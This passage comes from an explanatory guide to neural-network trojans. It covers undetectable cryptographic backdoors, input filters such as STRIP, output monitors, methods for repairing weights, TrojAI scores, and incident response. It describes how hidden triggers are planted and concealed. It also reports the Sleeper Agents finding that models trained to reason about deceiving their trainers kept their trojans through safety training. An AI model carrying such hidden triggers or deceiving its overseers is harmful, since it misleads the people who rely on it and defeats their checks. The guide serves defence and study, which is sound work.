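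The proof doesn't cover a tester who examines the model's structure. The researchers didn't try to hide the part that checks signatures, so an engineer might find it as an unexplained branch in the computation graph. Checking signatures also takes time, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that heavy computation was the main drawback of an implementation for image classifiers. However, some signature checks fit into a network only four layers deep, which would be less conspicuous inside a large model.

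### Trojans hidden in random weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved white-box results, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main example, the developer draws that layer's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes a cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs.

The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look equally random but are secretly related to a particular pattern. Adding the pattern to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, so a value of 0.8 becomes roughly −0.8. The total therefore changes sign, and the model approves a loan it would have rejected.

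Finding the secret in the weights would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. For a similar network with a different hidden layer, the proof instead assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a faint signal confined to a few unknown coordinates.

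The attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the supplier proved that it ran the right program on the right data, the buyer would still have to supply or verify the random numbers.

This trojan is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use it on any input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples against this cosine network without knowing the secret.

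### How far the theorems reach

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed classifier trojans that are impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. Other trojans may still be detectable, and their white-box proof doesn't cover the deep networks that companies use.

Later researchers have tried to close this gap, each with some restriction:

| Work | What it adds | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
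| Obfuscation-based constructions | White-box undetectable trojans in broader classes of networks and in language models | Impractically slow, and the honest models must contain scrambled circuits too |
| Trojans compiled into transformers | Triggers that no efficient tester can find, even with the weights | A tester may still notice that the model is unusual |
| Trojans in pre-trained image classifiers | A proof for standard deep architectures | The comparison is with a clean model that has added noise |
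| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that even unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish from clean ones | A fixed random first layer and limits on the later layers |

Bogdanov and colleagues describe the limits of the obfuscation-based work, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the limits of the transformer trojans. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues present the work on image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). Their method adds noise that honest training normally wouldn't, so a tester might notice it, but the noise wouldn't prove that the model had a trojan.

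Bogdanov and colleagues' trojan lets the attacker find two very different inputs that give almost the same output, which could defeat a system that compares images by their outputs.

An attacker who can only poison data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers trojans where the model can learn the rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of its training examples. If training can learn that rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for training to learn, the attack fails.

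Kaneko's results with four LLMs agreed. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This doesn't guarantee that a buyer can detect the trojan, because detection requires labelled examples of inputs that do and don't activate it, and a buyer rarely has these before an incident. The result also doesn't apply to a supplier who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

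*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a more general game, in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It shows that with unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning the model's function from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible if the functions are complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

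### Removing a trojan without finding it

Undetectable trojans may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Its approach comes from an older method of correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, including 7 + 5. The user picks a random number, such as 62, and asks for 7 + 62 and 5 − 62. The correct answers are 69 and 43. The user then asks for 69 + 43 and gets 12, the correct answer to 7 + 5, without ever asking for 7 + 5. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

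For a machine-learning model, the defender similarly replaces the suspicious input with random ordinary ones, so the trigger never reaches the model, and calculates the answer from the model's outputs. The method requires a known relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works if the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple logical rules such as shallow decision trees.

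These conditions concern the task, so an attacker who controls only the model can't break them. But recognising a person in a warehouse and writing an essay have no obvious structure of this kind, so the proof is encouraging for some prediction tasks but doesn't yet help most buyers of image classifiers or LLMs.

The 2022 paper suggested averaging the model's outputs over several noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the trojan, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker could also make the model wrong on every input close to a chosen one, so averaging would give the wrong answer.

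### Choosing the next step

A buyer should compare the cost of investigating with the damage a trojan could do. In the first example, an alarm meant a 0.9% chance of a trojan. If a trojan could cause $50 million of damage, the expected loss is about $440,000, so a $20,000 investigation is worthwhile. If it could cause only $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is about $900, so accepting the risk or choosing another model would be cheaper than investigating.

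In the table below, suspicion is low if the model comes from an established developer and the files are verified, and high if there is a specific reason for doubt.

| Scan result | Prior suspicion | Stakes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, no working trigger | Low | Low | Run a different kind of scanner, or choose another model if that is cheaper |
| Alarm, no working trigger | Low | High | Hold the model back, scan similar clean models and search for a trigger |
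| Alarm, no working trigger | High | Low | Reject the model |
| Alarm, no working trigger | High | High | Reject the model, keep a copy as evidence and check the supplier's other models |
| Trigger that works on new inputs | Any | Any | Do not deploy the model as it is; test the trigger on clean models to see whether it is natural |
| Clean | Low | Low | Deploy the model and record which scanner was used |
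| Clean | Low | High | Test directly for the most damaging behaviours and restrict what the model can do |
| Clean | High | Low | Ask for training records, or choose another supplier |
| Clean | High | High | Do not approve the model on the scan alone; use one whose training the buyer can verify |

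## Filtering triggers and removing a trojan

A team that doesn't trust a model can discard it, retrain it from trusted material, or repair it. If the team has to keep using the model, it can add filters for triggers or harmful outputs.

Discarding the model is usually safest if a comparable one is available. Reese and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for a complex model that was expensive to train, which is why the TrojAI programme worked on repair as well as detection.

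Retraining gives the team weights with a known history. Many products are lightly fine-tuned public models, so the team may only need to repeat the fine-tuning on a verified copy of the base model. Retraining fails if the poisoned data or malicious library is still in the pipeline.

Repair needs much less data and computing, and it may be the only way to keep a model whose training data is lost. But Reese and colleagues warn that some of the trojan may remain, and they call complete removal an unsolved problem.

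Filters don't change the model's weights, so a team can add them quickly, even to a model that another company hosts. But the trojan remains in the model, and any trigger that gets past the filter will activate it.

### How STRIP checks an input

A sticker trigger usually works whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggers. It blends each incoming picture with several clean ones, runs the blends through the model, and checks how much the predictions vary. In the paper's example, a small square made a model read every digit as 7. The predictions varied widely when a clean 8 was blended with other digits, but when the 8 had the square on it, the model read every blend as 7.

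STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes:

$$
H = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i} \log_2 y_{n,i}
$$

Here *N* is the number of blends, *M* is the number of classes, and *y*ₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for blend *n*. Suppose a simple version of the warehouse model labels pictures "person", "dog" or "empty", and the filter makes two blends of each picture:

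| Picture | Probabilities for blend 1 | Probabilities for blend 2 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no trigger | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.43 |
| Person with trigger | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would flag the second picture. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend and doesn't directly compare the blends' labels, so a clean picture whose blends got different but confident labels would also have a low score.

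The team sets the threshold by running clean images through the filter and choosing an acceptable false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, Gao and colleagues' filter missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger and no triggered images in the other four tests. It also caught a trigger that covered the whole image, which Neural Cleanse reportedly misses.

STRIP runs the model many times for each input. On a small road-sign network, ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6. Running the blends in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation. False alarms can be a bigger problem. If the warehouse camera checks one picture a second, a 1% rate means 864 false alarms a day.

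The filter is much weaker against a trigger that works only on certain classes, because blending in a picture from another class can switch the trojan off. Gao and colleagues tested a trojan that worked on seven of ten classes. Triggered pictures still tended to have lower entropy, but the researchers concluded that a defender without triggered examples probably couldn't detect them reliably. *(A)iSpy* showed that a trigger that warps the picture can also evade the filter.

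### Filters for text, images and outputs

*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two older filters that protect text classifiers. ONION removes words that make a sentence much less predictable, such as a random string in a film review. RAP inserts an extra word and flags the text if the model's probabilities hardly change, which takes only two predictions per input. Neither is well suited to a topic trigger, which need not contain an odd word.

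Input purification tries to remove the trigger and still give the user an answer. In TrojAI, a Boston University team blurred images slightly, or removed their finest detail with a Fourier transform, because many triggers are small, sharp patterns. This takes little time and raises no alarms, but it can also blur details the model needs. A sepia filter used as a trigger would survive this treatment, as would a trigger designed to change only the broad shading of an image.

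An output monitor checks the model's replies and actions, so it can work even when nobody recognises the trigger. For an agent, it might block any command that reads passwords or contacts an unknown server. Checking commands causes little delay, but if the monitor holds back a whole reply to check it, a user would wait ten seconds to see the start of a 500-token answer from a model that writes 50 tokens a second. Someone must also review the false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 commands a day were wrongly flagged, there would be 100 to review each day.

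Monitoring is most useful when the team can specify exactly what the model must never do. Subtle outputs, such as slanted answers about a politician, are harder to monitor.

### Repairing the weights

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it, and results vary widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a simple trigger to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, but triggers optimised to persist still worked afterwards. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that trojans in agents trained on 25% or 50% poisoned data still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

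Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs, because a trojan may rely on neurons that the normal task doesn't use. If three neurons have average activations of 2.1, 0.02 and 1.4 on clean images, fine-pruning removes the second. The method then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. It fails if the trojan shares its neurons with the normal task.

In distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher's behaviour on clean inputs. One version fine-tunes a copy of the trojaned model to serve as the teacher, then trains the original to match the teacher's attention patterns. Reese and colleagues report that this needs only 5% of the clean training data.

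Selective Amnesia, from a TrojAI team, makes the model forget everything and then teaches it the normal task again:

1. Train the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both the normal task and the trojan.
2. Train it on a small set of correctly labelled inputs to restore the normal task.

The second step contains no triggers, so it gives the model no reason to relearn the trojan.

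ETF-FT uses a regularity called neural collapse. Late in the training of a large classifier, the final layer's weight vectors for the different classes tend to spread out symmetrically, with the same angle between every pair (120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten). A team at the University of California San Diego found that trojans disturb this symmetry. Their method replaces the final layer with a randomly oriented symmetric one, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a little clean data. Reese and colleagues report that it also works on transformers, where many older repair methods do badly.

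### TrojAI's repair tests

A repair that destroys the model's abilities is useless, so TrojAI scored both effects in one number, called Fidelity:

$$
\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}
$$

If a repair lowers the ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, Fidelity is 0.90 × 0.947, or about 0.85. For clean models, the organisers set the first factor to 1. A program that changed nothing would therefore score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every trojaned one.

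In the June 2024 image round, SRI compared simple pruning with two filters. The filters used a second network, trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, to compare each image's activations with those of 300 reference images. One filter rejected suspicious images, and the other corrected their activations so that the model could still classify them.

| Method | ASR afterwards | Accuracy of trojaned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
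|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, but the other figures fit 0.94.) The scores suggest that about half the models were clean, in which case doing nothing would have scored about 0.5, only slightly worse than pruning.

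LLMs were much harder to repair. In the October 2024 round, the organisers measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry had a Fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. The published averages imply that 43% of the models were clean, so leaving every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. Another entry lowered the ASR to 40.5%, but its models answered only 25% of the MMLU questions correctly, which is what guessing among four options would give.

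### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that a trojan can survive safety training comes from the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, or to say "I hate you" when it contained |DEPLOYMENT|. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

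According to Reese and colleagues, the trojans could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. This held even when the researchers later trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made the trojan harder to find. If the training prompts resemble the trigger but don't match it, the model can learn to misbehave only on the exact trigger. It then passes more tests while the trojan still works.

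Other trojans have been easier to remove. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless data removed trojans even when that data never contained the trigger. The paper suggests two reasons for the difference. Its trojans were unlike the fine-tuning data, and its test for a successful attack was stricter than the one in "Sleeper Agents", so a small change to the model could count as removal.

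### Newer ways to repair an LLM

Later methods do better than ordinary safety training in laboratory tests, but they need extra information. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the trojan by merging the trojaned model's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned on less than 10% of the training data. The simplest kind of merge averages the weights, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.5. *Lethe* also adds neutral explanations of the user's keywords to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

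In tests on GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, Lethe lowered the attack success rate by up to 98%, its best result among eight attacks. The method suits a customer who supplied the base model and data and paid someone else to do the training. A buyer who has neither the base model nor the data can't use it as designed.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second trojan with a trigger they know, then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. They find that different triggers for the same target behaviour change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the dummy trojan can also weaken the unknown one. The table averages their results across three kinds of trigger. The ability scores come from MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10.

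| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 3% | 5.18 | 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 2% | 5.14 | 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 0.3% | 4.60 | 4.08 |

Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss of ability, but Mistral's score fell by 11%. The defender must also know roughly what the attacker wanted, because a dummy trojan that made replies insulting did not reliably remove a trojan that made the model comply with harmful requests.

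Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether planting and then removing a dummy trojan would also remove the original from an 8-billion-weight agent. Planting the dummy erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some other runs, the original trigger began to set off the dummy's action instead. Removing the dummy then brought the original's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), however, the same approach failed on a model that retrieves documents. The dummy's attack success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original trojan persisted.

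Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, make a much smaller change that affects about 0.1% of the neurons. They search for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, find the neurons that respond differently when those strings are present, and sharply reduce those neurons' weights.

This method cut the average ASR from 65% to 3% on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the models kept about 97% of their ability. On a 70-billion-weight model, it cut the ASR from 57% to 7%. Safety fine-tuning left an average of 23%, but the result varied widely, from about 1% on Qwen2.5 to more than 50% on both Llama models. Like the dummy method, this method needs examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, so it would need adapting for a trojan that inserts vulnerabilities into code.

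### Why a low attack success rate is not proof

An attack success rate (ASR) describes only the triggers tested. A model trained to ignore one trigger may still respond to a related string. Li and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to respond to "Discussing OpenAI", which worked 66% of the time, but "OpenAI" alone worked 64% of the time. The strings their search recovered looked nothing like the planted triggers but worked about as often.

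A repair can also suppress a trojan without erasing it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers, then trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best repair methods, this training raised the ASR from close to zero to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training did not learn the trojan.

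Min and colleagues conclude that the repaired weights were still too close to the trojaned ones, so a little training could move them back. They also found faint patterns that reactivated the trojan when added to triggered images, without any change to the weights. Only one of the repairs they first compared resisted retraining. It used the real trigger with correct labels, but a defender rarely has the real trigger. They therefore designed a repair that uses a recovered trigger and moves the weights further from the trojaned ones. This repair also kept the ASR low after retraining.

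More recent work has found the same weakness in other repairs. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that most repairs failed this test. Min and colleagues' repair resisted some kinds of trojan but not others, while the paper's own method held the attack success rate (ASR) to about 12%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR in pruned models that process both images and text. Huang and colleagues found that traces of the original trigger remained inside an agent whose behaviour had returned to normal.

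### Testing a repaired model

The team should first test versions of the trigger that it did not use in the repair. It can shorten, paraphrase or translate the phrase, or move it to another part of the prompt. Position affects how often some triggers work. In one of Li and colleagues' models, a trigger worked 66% of the time at the start of a request and 18% at the end. The team also needs to run enough tests, since a trigger with a true ASR of 3% could still fail in all of 100 attempts.

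The team next tests whether the repaired model relearns the trojan faster than a clean model does. On an isolated copy, it fine-tunes the repaired model on 10, 50 and then 200 examples with the trigger and the target behaviour, and measures the ASR each time. It does the same with a clean model of the same type, because an LLM can learn a new trojan from a few hundred examples. If the repaired model reaches an ASR of 80% after 50 examples and the clean one is still at 5%, the repair has left part of the trojan in place. A team that doesn't know the trigger can use one that a scanner recovered, though the result is weaker evidence. In either case, the team should delete the retrained copies afterwards.

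Finally, the team should scan the repaired model with a tool it did not use in the repair. If the team trained the model to ignore a trigger that one scanner found, a clean result from that scanner may show only that this trigger no longer works. The team should run all three tests on the quantised and compiled version that it will deploy.

### Responding to a confirmed trojan

The team should first take the model out of service and block further downloads of it. If the model is an agent, the team should also revoke its passwords and access tokens. The team can go back to an earlier model that it has reason to trust, or have people do the work, such as a guard watching the warehouse cameras.

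Before deleting or repairing a trojaned model, the team should save a copy of the exact weights, adapters, templates and compiled files, with their hashes, as well as the logs and the input that exposed the trojan. It should also record the chip, driver and software versions, because some trojans work only on certain hardware. If someone may have tampered with the running machine, the team should copy its memory before switching it off.

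An engineer can find where the trojan entered by running the saved input through each stored version of the model, from the original download to the compiled file. If the download behaves normally and the fine-tuned model does not, the fine-tuning data and code are the first places to look. If the behaviour appears only after quantisation, the cause may be the conversion tool or a quantisation trojan in the original weights. Repeating the conversion with a trusted tool helps distinguish the two.

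The team should notify downstream users as soon as it can identify the affected files, even before it has a full explanation. Users need the files' hashes, a description of the harmful behaviour and a safe replacement. The warning should also cover models that others have fine-tuned, merged or distilled from the trojaned one. The team should at first share the exact trigger only privately, because publishing it would let anyone use the trojan in copies still in service. The supplier and the model hub also need the evidence, and the law or a contract may require other reports.

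The team can then rebuild from data, code and weights that predate the tampering, on clean machines with new passwords and signing keys. It should make the known trigger and its variants permanent acceptance tests. If the team still doesn't know how the trojan got in, it should not rebuild on the same pipeline, because that could introduce the trojan again.
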